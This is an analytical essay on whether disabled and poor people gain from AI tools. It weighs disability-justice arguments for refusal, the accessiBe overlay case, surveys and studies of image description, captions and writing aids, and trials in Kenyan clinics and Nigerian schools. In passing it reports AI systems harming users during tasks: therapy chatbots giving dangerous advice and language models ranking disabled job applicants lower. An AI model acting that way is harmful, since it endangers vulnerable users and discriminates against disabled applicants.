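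Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper's main argument is that AI offers individuals a way to cope with collective failures. People who cannot afford therapy talk to a free chatbot, and people who cannot get accommodations at school or work use a program to plan their day. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper think this puts the strain on the disabled person and draws attention away from the society that produced the problem.

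They reject chatbot therapy partly because it can hurt the person using it. They cite news reports of suicides that families blame on chatbots, and a Stanford study in which therapy services built on language models stigmatised conditions such as schizophrenia and addiction. People who don't accept disability justice can still agree with this objection, because a service that endangers its user is bad for her regardless of how it affects anyone else.

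Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper find it harder to reject AI help with executive function, the mental work of planning and organising tasks, and they call this help "admittedly compelling". People with ADHD often struggle with such work, and programs such as Goblin Tools and ChatGPT can draft an outline or condense a long text. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper still reject this use of AI on two grounds.

Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper say that the software lets people skip the work of learning to cope, so the difficulty returns later. They cite an MIT study in which people who used a language model to write essays did worse over four months than people who did not, though they concede that the study was about writing essays. The argument also fits poorly with their criticism of the medical model of disability for treating the individual as the problem, since asking people with ADHD to internalise coping methods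 is another way of asking the individual to change. A human note-taker doesn't teach a student to take notes either, but that would be a poor reason to deny the student one.

Their other ground is competing access needs, cases in which something that helps one disabled person or group harms another. For example, a lip-reader needs a bright room, but someone prone to migraines may need a dim one. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper argue that generative AI harms other disabled people too, so someone with ADHD should not consider only how it affects her. They list wider harms, including energy use, mistreatment of workers, linguistic discrimination and false information, but treat the details as outside the zine's scope.

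The comparison with lighting is weak for one student's outline. In a room, the person with the migraine is present and can ask someone to turn the lights down. The harms on the zine's list come from millions of people using AI, and one student's abstention would barely reduce them. The conflict becomes much more direct when an institution makes decisions because the tool exists. If a college stopped paying for human note-takers because ChatGPT can summarise readings, a student with ADHD might manage perfectly well, but a deaf student who depended on the note-taker would not. The deaf student would have a complaint against the college, and a good reason to ask other disabled students to support it.

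Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper conclude that generative AI does not benefit anyone, disabled or not, but their own example contradicts this. A student with ADHD who uses it to hand in an essay she could not otherwise have organised has gained something, even if she has also put off learning to plan. Elsewhere they make the more modest claim that the costs significantly outweigh the benefits, which is all their case for refusal requires. On that claim, some disabled people would still lose by refusing AI, and the question is what they should get instead. Proper accommodations are the obvious answer, but Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper themselves say that many people with ADHD cannot get them, and a student with an essay due on Friday cannot wait for them.

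### Products that disabled people refused

Disabled people's rejection of accessibility overlays is a much stronger case for refusal. An overlay is software that a website's owner adds so that visitors can change the site's appearance, for instance by enlarging the text. Some vendors also promise that it will make the site accessible automatically. The New York vendor accessiBe claimed that one line of code would immediately meet 30 per cent of the requirements of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard. It said AI would meet the other 70 per cent within 48 hours, according to *AI Company Required to Pay $1 Million*, a summary by the law firm Hunton.

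In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that accessiBe would pay $1 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented what its overlay software could do. The FTC alleged that the software failed on basic parts of websites such as menus, headings, tables and images. It also accused accessiBe of presenting third-party reviews as independent without disclosing its connections to the reviewers. The FTC's order, which became final in April 2025, forbids misleading claims but does not ban overlays. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, called the payment a pittance compared with the company's reported 2024 revenue of $51.3 million.

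Disabled people had objected years before the FTC acted. Gotcha Mobi's *Are You Using an Accessibility Overlay to Help Disabled Users?* reports that Steve Clower, a blind software developer, published a guide to blocking accessiBe after his apartment building put it on its website. More than 230 people endorsed an early version of the *Overlay Fact Sheet*, a statement against the products, and Karl Groves, who promotes it, writes that many of them were disabled. The number later passed 800. In a survey by the accessibility group WebAIM, 67 per cent of all respondents and 72 per cent of disabled respondents rated overlays as not effective. These figures come second-hand from Fighting Talk's *Why I don’t use accessibility overlays (and why you shouldn’t either)*, whose writer had signed the fact sheet.

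The European Disability Forum (EDF), an umbrella body for organisations of disabled people, issued the *Joint Statement on Accessibility Overlays* with the IAAP, a professional association. They accept that some overlay functions help some users, but say that most are redundant. In a summary, the EDF explains that browsers and devices already offer similar features, and that some overlays interfere with the assistive technology disabled people already use. The two organisations also say that AI has great potential to improve accessibility, although nothing so far can instantly fix an inaccessible site. They therefore reject one kind of product but leave room for better ones. Illinois DoIT, the state's technology department, takes a similarly conditional position in *Accessibility Overlays*. It advises against overlays on government websites for now, but allows that they may eventually become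 effective.

Carleton University in Canada decided not to use an accessibility overlay because its staff heard from disabled people. The university's *Overly Overlaid With Over-Promising* describes how an employee who had been looking at overlays attended an online accessibility conference in 2021, where speaker after speaker warned against them, many from personal experience as disabled web users.

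A website's owner buys an overlay and may never need it, while a blind visitor gets it without asking and can only try to switch it off or block it. Schindel chose her own software and can stop using it at any time. The rejection of overlays is therefore good evidence against products that other people buy for disabled people, but much weaker evidence about tools that disabled people choose for themselves. Most users also lose little by refusing overlays, since they can usually change the text size in the browser.

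### Refusers who speak for other people

Morris, the novelist who resigned from NaNoWriMo's board, wrote that generative AI is not a tool to help disabled people write, and said she knew this from listening to disabled friends. That is better than asking no one, but a few friends, who may well share her views on writing, cannot support a claim about all disabled people. Schindel, who uses AI to clean up dictation, is a counterexample unless that does not count as help with writing.

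Disabled refusers can overreach in the same way. The Boss Rush writer is the best judge of whether they need AI themselves, but the same post describes depending on AI as "lowering" oneself, which also judges other disabled writers who do depend on it. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper are more careful in questioning how much of the research on disability and AI comes from disabled authors, and in admitting that their own zine lacks valuable perspectives. Even so, they write that AI "benefits none of us", and "us" includes the people whose perspectives are missing.

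Dabble's *Moving Forward* (2024), a response from another NaNoWriMo sponsor, objects that the organisers used words like "ableism" reductively to dismiss dissent. A refuser who repeats Polk's comments to dismiss Schindel uses a disabled writer's words in much the same way. The survey average for disabled Americans is mildly favourable, which fits neither "disabled people want AI" nor "disabled people reject AI".

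### A rule for both sides

People who cite a group as a reason to accept or refuse AI should say which members they asked, and about which use of AI. If they asked nobody, they should speak only for themselves. NaNoWriMo's organisers could have pointed out that editing is expensive, and Morris could have complained that AI companies trained their models on her books, without either saying what disabled people need.

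One person's testimony can disprove a sweeping claim. Schindel's account shows that AI helps some disabled writers, and Polk's shows that not all disabled writers want that help. Neither account shows how many others agree. Asking people also can't settle every question of fact. A blind user is the best judge of whether an overlay interferes with her screen reader, the program that reads pages aloud, but a student cannot tell from her own experience whether planning software is weakening her memory. Finding that out takes a study, and it doesn't matter whether the researchers are disabled.

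When disabled or poor people disagree about using an AI tool, the next step depends on whether one person's use burdens another. If it doesn't, each person should decide for herself, and nobody should require the tool or shame people who use it. NaNoWriMo could have applied this rule to editing software by telling participants that they could choose whether to use it. Generated novels are a harder case, because authors whose books companies used to train AI without permission will say that they are burdened. Writers who use AI, including disabled writers, should listen to them too.

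If one person's use does burden another, the people affected have to decide together, and a majority vote is not enough. Suppose most disabled visitors to a website find its overlay obstructive, but a few like its large print. The owner should show those few how to get large print in their browsers, then remove the overlay. In general, people should have a substitute before they lose a tool. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper can fairly urge other people with ADHD to give up planning software, but a college that wanted to ban the software on their advice would first have to provide the accommodations that its students now lack.

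The rule has practical problems. A small charity cannot run a survey before every announcement, and a vendor can easily find a disabled consultant who agrees with it. The people who are easiest to ask tend to be articulate, online and already organised. Poor writers, for example, were almost absent from the NaNoWriMo dispute, though the organisers had alleged classism as well as ableism. WIRED quoted a disabled writer and a neurodivergent one, but nobody who said they could not afford an editor.

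## Benefit to disabled people: what AI tools do and where they fail

The denial objection depends on AI tools being useful to the people who would lose them, which varies with the tool and with who chose it. A blind person can choose to have a language model read a medicine label aloud. An employer can use the same model to rank job applicants, who may never learn that a program has processed their CVs.

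### What disabled AI users reported

The broadest recent evidence comes from a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a charity, reported in the white paper *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, March 2026). The survey covered 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled adults in the United States between July and October 2025. A working group of 19 disability organisations helped shape the questions, and people could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. The disabled participants included 368 people who were blind or had low vision, 228 with ADHD, 128 autistic people, 88 who were deaf or hard of hearing, and 31 with speech disabilities.

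Everyone in the survey already used AI at least occasionally, so the survey cannot show how many disabled people AI helps, and it leaves out those who refuse AI or cannot get it. Four in ten participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, and 84 per cent had jobs. Silverman and colleagues also counted Siri, Alexa and ordinary automatic captions as AI, so some answers are not about generative AI.

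Disabled participants differed most from others in using AI to turn information into a form they could use. Among them, 44 per cent had used it to describe images, compared with 26 per cent of non-disabled participants, and 25 per cent used AI captions at work, compared with 14 per cent. However, they used AI slightly less for notes and writing (58 per cent, compared with 64 per cent). This counts against the idea that disabled people in general have a special need for AI writing tools, though an average over so many conditions could hide the needs of people like Schindel, for whom typing is painful. Among people who used AI in their jobs, 56 per cent said it made the work easier and 44 per cent said harder, with no major difference by disability.

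Silverman and colleagues also asked whether a mistake by an AI tool had ever hurt people or made their lives harder. Among disabled participants, 91 users of image descriptions and 72 users of captions described such a mistake. Based on the survey's percentages, that is about one in five disabled users of image descriptions and one in six disabled users of captions. Fewer than one in ten non-disabled users of either tool reported one. Disabled people may run into more errors because they use the tools more often, or each error may harm them more because they depend on the answer. One participant used AI to read tax forms that did not work with a screen reader, and avoided serious filing mistakes only by checking with a human.

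About 8 per cent of participants had used AI for therapy. Of those who had also seen a human therapist, 43 per cent found AI less helpful and 29 per cent more helpful. Four people reported dangerous responses, such as dieting advice for someone with an eating disorder.

The white paper does not recommend refusing AI, but several of its recommendations would limit how organisations use it. Silverman and colleagues want companies to let users check what a tool tells them, process sensitive information on the user's own device, and make it easy to switch to a human. They want publishers to make documents accessible from the start, instead of leaving disabled readers to repair them with their own AI. They also say AI should not replace human accessibility experts. They ask governments for enforceable rules on hiring and health-benefit algorithms. They ask schools and employers to allow AI for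 specific access tasks, which amounts to an exemption, and to teach students how using AI to support learning differs from cheating.

### Describing images to blind people

Before AI could describe photographs, blind people had to ask someone what was in them. Friends and relatives did much of this work, and services such as Be My Eyes and Aira later connected blind people to sighted helpers by live video. Over the past decade, apps such as Microsoft's Seeing AI have offered automatic captions, but these were often poor. In one study, Seeing AI and a similar product read every word of flat print such as magazines, but only 13 per cent of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

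Newer models are much better at this. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. Participants took a photo, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about it. The researchers compared the app's output with the photos in 551 diary entries and found no invented details in 92 per cent of the descriptions. Satisfaction averaged 4.13 out of 5, compared with 2.76 for an older captioning model in an earlier study by the same team.

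In that earlier study, only 32 per cent of descriptions matched how a person would have described the scene. The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored them differently and a single sentence leaves little room for error. All 20 participants were experienced users of such apps. But the improvement is too large for these differences to explain fully.

The app did worse when people asked questions. About 22 per cent of its answers contained false information, and it declined to answer in another 11 per cent of cases. When the question involved reading text or interpreting graphics, the error rate was 35 per cent. The mistakes were often small and plausible, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or 200 milligrams of a medicine instead of 100. Participants asked about medicines, dosages and allergens, although the researchers had told them not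 to rely on the app alone for critical decisions.

Blind users noticed errors mainly when they already knew something about the answer or acted on it. One man learned that the app had misread his aeroplane seat number when he boarded. An AFB participant asked an app for the directions on a tube of skin medication, was told to chew four tablets twice a day, and recognised the mistake because it was absurd. A plausible error, such as a doubled dose of a real tablet, would be harder to notice. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that low satisfaction ratings usually came from people who had some idea of the right answer, so high ratings partly reflect unnoticed errors. OpenAI has released stronger models since, and current error rates are probably lower. But blind users still cannot check answers visually, and may verify them less often as errors become rarer.

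In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested how well blind people catch such errors. They gave 15 regular users of image-description tools nine difficult images and asked them to point out unreliable claims in the descriptions. With a single description, participants found an average of 0.53 unreliable claims per image and rated the description 5.78 out of 7 for reliability. With a summary showing where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed, they found 2.62 per image and rated reliability 3.93.

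Part of that fivefold gain is automatic, since nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find than one. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. The ratings are still worrying, because people trusted a single description most when they were least able to judge it. Missing detail was the reason for more than half the claims they flagged in single descriptions, but a false description can be very detailed. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on 3D modelling by blind makers, cites research in which blind people sometimes treated AI as more authoritative than it is, and became more sceptical when they could explore an image by touch.

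Blind people already have ways to check an AI image description. They retake the photo, run it through another app, use touch or smell, or ask a sighted person when the stakes are high. These methods take time, and asking a sighted person gives up some of the independence the app offered and can also give up privacy. In the AFB survey, 60 per cent of blind and low-vision people who used image descriptions would rather have AI than a human read them a sensitive document if the tool neither saved nor shared the image. Only 16 per cent would if the tool shared it with a technology company.

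### Writing and conversation

Dyslexic students relied on spellcheckers, proofreaders and university support staff before chatbots existed. In *Exploring the affordances of generative AI in academic writing*, Zhao, Chen and Cox (2025) asked disabled students at the University of Sheffield what generative AI added. In February and March 2024 they sent a survey to all 7,188 students registered with the university's disability service and received 124 valid responses, fewer than 2 per cent. Students who cared about AI were probably more likely to reply.

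Thirty students valued AI for proofreading and 21 for help putting unclear ideas into words. Another 22 struggled with long readings, which some of them asked ChatGPT to summarise. One dyslexic student had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to reword hard questions more simply. But 120 of the 124 students worried that the tools would give them false information, and 85 worried about losing their own voice.

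How easily these students can catch an error depends on the task. They can review each correction a program proposes and reject it, though dyslexia may make that slower. But a student who asked for a summary because she could not get through the reading cannot check the summary without doing the reading, so she is in much the same position as a blind person with an image description.

Fear of punishment also kept some students from using AI. Among the 124 students, 116 worried that the university would accuse them of misconduct, and one avoided the tools partly because the rules were unclear. Universities could help by stating exactly which uses they permit. Nearly all the students wanted a say in the policy.

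Autistic people use chatbots for a different kind of writing help. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* that autistic users had ChatGPT rewrite their messages in the style non-autistic people expect and explain what other people's messages meant. Without it, they had to do this work alone or ask someone they trusted. ChatGPT may reduce the effort, but they still do the adapting, while a colleague who finds their messages blunt does not have to change anything.

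Ma and colleagues also describe users who recognised themselves in ChatGPT's writing, one of whom concluded that "either ChatGPT is autistic or I am really AI". Some felt understood instead of defective, which is a benefit. But recognising oneself in a chatbot's prose is poor evidence of being autistic, and some users treated it as confirmation that they were.

People who ask an AI tool for advice about other people have difficulty checking the answer. An autistic worker who asks whether an email sounds rude is asking because she can't tell, so she can't easily judge the answer either. Her colleagues could judge it, but they see only the email she finally sends. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which autistic workers described a language model as "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication. That remark is strong evidence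 of how lonely their situation was, but it doesn't show that the advice was good. To show that, a study would need to ask the people who received the messages.

### Planning and focus

People with ADHD have long managed their work with written lists, timers, tutors and friends who sit with them while they study. Chatbots add help that is available late at night. In the Sheffield survey, 13 students said they struggled to begin academic work, and 17 said AI helped them break a task into steps without becoming overwhelmed. A student with ADHD called ChatGPT the "one go to" for structuring essays. A disabled participant in the AFB survey liked having an AI tutor "who never tires of helping explain something to me" and wrote that humans often become frustrated.

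Errors in a plan usually do little harm. A student may lose an evening before she finds that an outline doesn't work. The harm is greater when the chatbot has misunderstood the assignment, because she may then follow a sensible plan and write an essay that doesn't fit the assignment.

These accounts are self-reported. Neither survey measured whether students handed in more work or earned better grades, and neither followed them long enough to test Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper's fear that such software keeps people from learning to plan. A human tutor could do everything the students describe, but a student who had one for an hour a week would be without that help the rest of the time.

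### Captions and speech devices

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people can use sign-language interpreters or professional captioners, who type what people say as they say it. Someone has to book and pay for these services, so people rarely arrange them for a chat by the coffee machine. Automatic captions are cheap and immediate, so they can give people access to conversations and videos that would otherwise have no captions.

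Captions also make serious mistakes. They gave one AFB participant the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony and showed another a racial slur that a coworker had not said. Only 4 per cent of caption users in the survey called them extremely accurate, while 53 per cent called them mostly accurate and 42 per cent somewhat accurate.

Disabled people in the survey rated captions as less accurate than non-disabled people did, but rated image descriptions as more accurate. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in image descriptions. This is plausible, but the caption ratings provide little evidence about deaf people. About 460 disabled participants used captions, and only 88 people in the whole survey were deaf or hard of hearing. At least four fifths of the disabled caption users therefore reported no hearing loss, and could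 compare the captions with what they heard. A deaf reader can spot a sentence that makes no sense, but not an error that reads naturally, such as a wrong date.

The evidence on speech devices is thinner. People who cannot rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which ranges from boards of letters or pictures to tablets that read typed text aloud. Typing on such a device is often slow, and a language model can turn a few typed words into a full sentence. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response by accessibility researchers to a US government request for comments, cites a study in which AAC users found AI helpful for entering text. Taheri and colleagues, in a review of the field, write that language models can both help and hinder these users' communication.

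The person using the device can usually read a suggested sentence before the device speaks it, so errors are easier to catch than in an image description. But rewriting the sentence takes the time the suggestion was supposed to save, and an impatient listener may tempt the user to accept wording that is only roughly right. The listener will take even that wording as the user's own. *Accessibility Considerations* warns that a tool can help an author communicate while erasing some of her cultural or personal way of speaking.

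AAC users also have less choice about privacy. Someone who speaks can lower her voice to discuss her health, but someone who needs a device must put the same words through its software. Human operators who relay phone calls for deaf people in the United States have strict duties of confidentiality, and *Accessibility Considerations* calls for comparable control over what AI companies store.

### Software that other people use on disabled applicants

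Employers and insurers also use AI to make decisions about disabled people. In the AFB survey, 197 job seekers had taken an automated test or interview. Of the disabled job seekers, 15 per cent had trouble other than running short of time or needing to change their device settings, compared with 5 per cent of the others. These percentages represent only 21 and 3 people. One blind applicant closed their screen reader because the test did not allow other programs, and hired a friend to click the buttons. Another asked ChatGPT to describe the images in a test and got descriptions that kept changing.

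Language models can also mark applicants down for being disabled. *Accessibility Considerations* reports an experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT two versions of the same CV, one with an extra leadership award, scholarship and presentation that all mentioned disability. ChatGPT usually favored the version without them, and how strongly it did so depended on the disability.

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave language models candidates with identical qualifications, experience and backgrounds for jobs such as cashier and software developer. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. Removing the question might not prevent this bias, since software can infer a disability from other details in an application (*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias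 Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, 2026).

Bias can also take the form of praise. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 2,820 hiring scenarios that varied the candidate's disability, gender, nationality and caste. Its measures included whether the models treated disabled people as inspirations, credited them with superhuman qualities or valued them as tokens. Tokenism rose sharply when disabled candidates also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste.

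All these experiments tested models in invented situations, and real employers may set up their software differently or overrule it. Human recruiters also discriminate against disabled people, so the right comparison is with how often they do so when judging the same applications. But the experiments are enough evidence that an employer who says automated screening is fair should have to prove it.

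The AFB figures on health care are much weaker evidence. A doctor or insurer had recently refused treatment or payment to almost 28 per cent of disabled participants, compared with 11 per cent of non-disabled participants. Nearly half of the disabled participants who were refused suspected that AI was involved. But disabled people generally need more care, which gives insurers more chances to refuse it, and Silverman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which refusals involved AI.

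### Stereotypes and disclosures

Models can also repeat stereotypes to disabled people who use them. Image generators have depicted disabled people as lonely, sad, old or even horrific, according to *Accessibility Considerations*. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled American adults about what they tell AI assistants. One, a writer with multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, asked ChatGPT what jobs would suit them, and it told them, in effect, to get better at taking criticism. A writing assistant suggested changing their biography to describe them as an author "despite having" multiple sclerosis.

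Users can often notice an insulting answer more easily than a misread dosage. But someone who recently became disabled, or who already believes the stereotype, may accept the answer as good advice.

Assistants also store what users tell them about a disability and bring it up in other conversations. Seven of the 12 people Taheri and colleagues interviewed welcomed this, because they no longer had to explain their needs each time. One was pleased that ChatGPT suggested wheelchair-accessible outings without being reminded. Others found that assistants used their information where it didn't apply. After a wheelchair user mentioned once that caregivers prepared drinks in the morning, the assistant ended every suggestion to have an evening glass of water with a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. Another assistant began treating details about one participant's clients as facts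 about the participant.

An assistant that remembered a user's disability did not always take it into account. When the same wheelchair user, who has muscular dystrophy, said they felt unwell, the assistant advised them to get up and take a walk.

The risk of disclosing a disability depends on who receives the information. Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell a person, because they did not expect software to judge them. One of them, who is blind, had told taxi drivers so that they could find each other, and had seen drivers cancel the ride. Three others thought mainly of the company that stores the conversation, and disclosed less. One participant wondered whether an AI company had rejected them for an internship because of what they had told its assistant, but had no evidence for this.

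One blind participant, who works in assistive technology, said they could be cautious about AI because they had a sighted spouse, a paid interpreting service and decades of experience without it. This supports the factual premise of the privilege objection.

### How well the evidence supports the denial objection

Image description gives the denial objection its best support. Researchers have checked apps' descriptions against photos that blind people took in daily life, and the new apps did far better than the old ones. The samples are small, but the result does not depend only on users' opinions. A blind person who gave up these apps would often have to wait for a human or go without. The same research is also the best evidence of hidden errors. Those errors are a reason to keep human helpers available for medicines, money and legal documents, but they don't justify taking the app away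 from someone who wants to find a tin of soup.

The case for AI captions is also good, though it rests more on people's evident use of them than on the studies here, which mostly report ratings. Their value depends on the alternative. Imperfect captions are a clear gain for a video that would otherwise have none. But if a hospital replaced its interpreter with captions, a deaf patient would be worse off, and refusing them would be in her interest.

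The evidence that AI tools help disabled people with writing, planning and reading other people's messages is mainly self-report. People are good judges of whether a tool lowers their anxiety or helps them start a task, but poorer judges of whether its summary was faithful or its social advice wise. Lower anxiety and an easier start count as benefits even if grades never improve. These uses also have the most alternatives that rely on other people or low-tech tools, though not everyone can get them.

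Hiring software does not support the objection. If an employer stops using a biased CV screener, disabled applicants lose nothing as long as whoever reads the applications instead is no worse. *Accessibility Considerations* favours much more AI development for disabled people, but it also quotes a rule that "algorithms that put a subset of the population at risk should not be deployed". A conditional refusal can follow that rule and still let people use the label reader.

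## Benefit where services are scarce: trials in health, schooling and business

Many disabled people who use AI tools can turn to a relative, a professional or another program when the tool fails, but poor people often have nobody to turn to. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A tool that did part of a missing doctor's work could help a patient in Nairobi far more than a writing assistant helps an American professor, and refusing it could do far more harm. Researchers have begun to test this in randomised trials, which assign the tool by lot so that the people with and without it start out alike on average.

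### A second opinion in Nairobi clinics

Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, often provide primary care in Kenya. At Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, some of them use AI Consult, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It checks the notes they type during a visit and shows a green signal if it finds no problem, a yellow one with guidance if it finds a small problem, and a red one as a warning if it finds something critical. The clinical officer still decides what to do.

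Vyonne Njeri, one of these officers, describes a case in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow box prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home. She finds the program's advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

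OpenAI and Penda published the first large study of the program, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, in July 2025. Over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the program made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study counted clinicians' errors but did not establish whether patients got better, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. In Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, a writer who hopes that AI could improve African primary care asks whether people are being honest about how much work remains.

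Agweyu and colleagues also studied patients' health, in a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics. They gave the program to 52 clinical officers but not to 51 others, and followed patients who came between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the symptoms had not cleared up. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinician had the program and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinician did not.

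After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the program lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent. The plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so they could not rule out that the program made no difference. Michigan Public reports the estimate as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the program. The adjustment is reasonable, though, because one clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group and only 9 per cent of those in the other group. If that clinic's patients were sicker than average, the unadjusted rates would make the program look worse than it was.

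Failures were so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, according to Bilal Mateen, who worked on the study. He is also chief AI officer at PATH, the charity that sponsored it, and hopes to bring the program to health systems around the world. The best estimate is five fewer failures for every 1,000 patients. That would matter across a country, but it is a much smaller benefit than the boy's story suggests.

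The trial provides stronger evidence that clinicians did their work well. Kenyan family physicians graded the records of 2,000 visits, and clinicians with the program had about 70 per cent higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. Because the program checks notes, part of this gain may be better record-keeping. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed malaria drugs or antibiotics for fever, or managed high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

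The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings. They rated 92 per cent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. The physicians thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 28 per cent of cases, so some patients probably missed out because clinicians did not act on good warnings. Requiring clinicians to follow the program might help more patients, but clinicians would also have to follow its unsafe advice.

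Using the model cost about four cents per patient. In a later analysis, Agweyu and colleagues found that antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. That saving would more than cover the cost of the model, but not necessarily the computers, support and training around it.

Every patient in the trial saw a clinical officer, so the trial compares clinicians who have AI with clinicians who do not. It provides no evidence about giving a chatbot to someone who cannot reach a clinic, but it is still relevant to people who lack good care. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 per cent of the deaths that health care could prevent in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. For them the problem is the quality of the care, which AI Consult aims to improve.

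The clinics in the trial were private, urban and unusually well run, with regular audits and feedback for staff. Agweyu and colleagues think the program might help more in places with lower standards. This is plausible, but the program needs electronic records, so a rural clinic that keeps its notes on paper could not use it without buying much else first.

### After-school tutoring in Nigeria

The best-known schooling trial from a poor country is *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study in Benin City, Nigeria. It offered an after-school English programme to first-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, at nine public schools. About half were interested, and a lottery decided which of them could attend. In twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024, pairs of pupils shared a computer and worked with Microsoft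 Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4.

Teachers opened each session with a prompt for the chatbot to act as a tutor instead of giving answers. They then walked around the room and kept pupils on task. The pupils who lost the lottery had only their ordinary lessons.

At the end of the programme, pupils who had won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a written test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 62% of it. Some of the gain came from questions about AI, which the other pupils had no lessons on. On English alone the gain was 0.24. The most convincing result is a gain of 0.21 on the schools' own end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the programme did.

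In the trial by De Simone and colleagues, 422 of the 657 pupils who won a place took the final test, compared with only 337 of the 671 who did not win one. The comparison would be unfair if the missing pupils in one group were weaker than those in the other. The researchers recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about who was missing, and it stayed positive. It halved to 0.16 when they left out the largest school, which had a third of the pupils in the programme. Analysts at the World Bank later confirmed that the published numbers can be recomputed from the data (*Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots*, 2025). That check can catch calculation errors, but it does not address any bias from the missing pupils.

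A bigger difficulty is that the programme gave pupils up to 18 extra hours of supervised English as well as a chatbot. A teacher setting exercises might have achieved some of the same gain. De Simone and colleagues mention an after-school programme in India that used adaptive software years before chatbots became common, and raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations and Hindi scores by 0.23 over four and a half months. The Nigerian trial is good evidence that the programme was better than no programme, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot was the best way to use the computer room.

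De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That implies that an ordinary year raises English scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the comparison reflects how little pupils learn in class as much as how much the chatbot helps. They also project that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. The upper figure exceeds the two standard deviations that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported in 1984 for one-to-one human tutoring, but it assumes that pupils would keep learning at the same pace for 36 weeks, which a six-week trial cannot establish.

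A newer trial in Sierra Leone used AI within normal lessons, so extra teaching time probably does not explain its gains. Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe it in a 2026 Stanford review of 52 studies rigorous enough to show the causal effects of AI in education. For eight weeks, maths teachers used Google's Gemini in half their lessons, with pupils working in pairs on goals their teacher had set, while other classes had standard teaching. The trial covered 1,423 pupils, and those who used Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations. Google helped to run the trial, so independent researchers should repeat it.

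### Pupils who did worse

Omorogbe Uyiosa, a pupil at one of the Edo schools, says in the World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* that AI can be anything "depending on the prompt you write". In Edo, teachers supplied the opening prompts. A trial in Türkiye tested what happens when pupils use a chatbot without prompts from teachers.

Bastani and colleagues, whose results Walker and colleagues summarise, gave about 1,000 high-school pupils four 90-minute maths sessions. Some pupils practised with a standard version of GPT-4, and others with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers but withheld the answers. The standard version improved practice grades but led to a 17 per cent drop on a later exam without AI, probably because pupils copied answers and so got less practice. The restricted version largely avoided the drop.

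This result shows that a free and capable tool can leave a learner worse off than no tool. It is consistent with the Nigerian result, since the Edo pupils took their test on paper and still came out ahead. But a school that cites Edo to justify handing out chatbot accounts without a teacher in the room or guidance on prompts would be copying the Turkish condition that failed. Walker and colleagues warn that the distinction between the two kinds of product is not settled, because in a more recent American study, students who got immediate answers with explanations did better than students whom the chatbot made wait.

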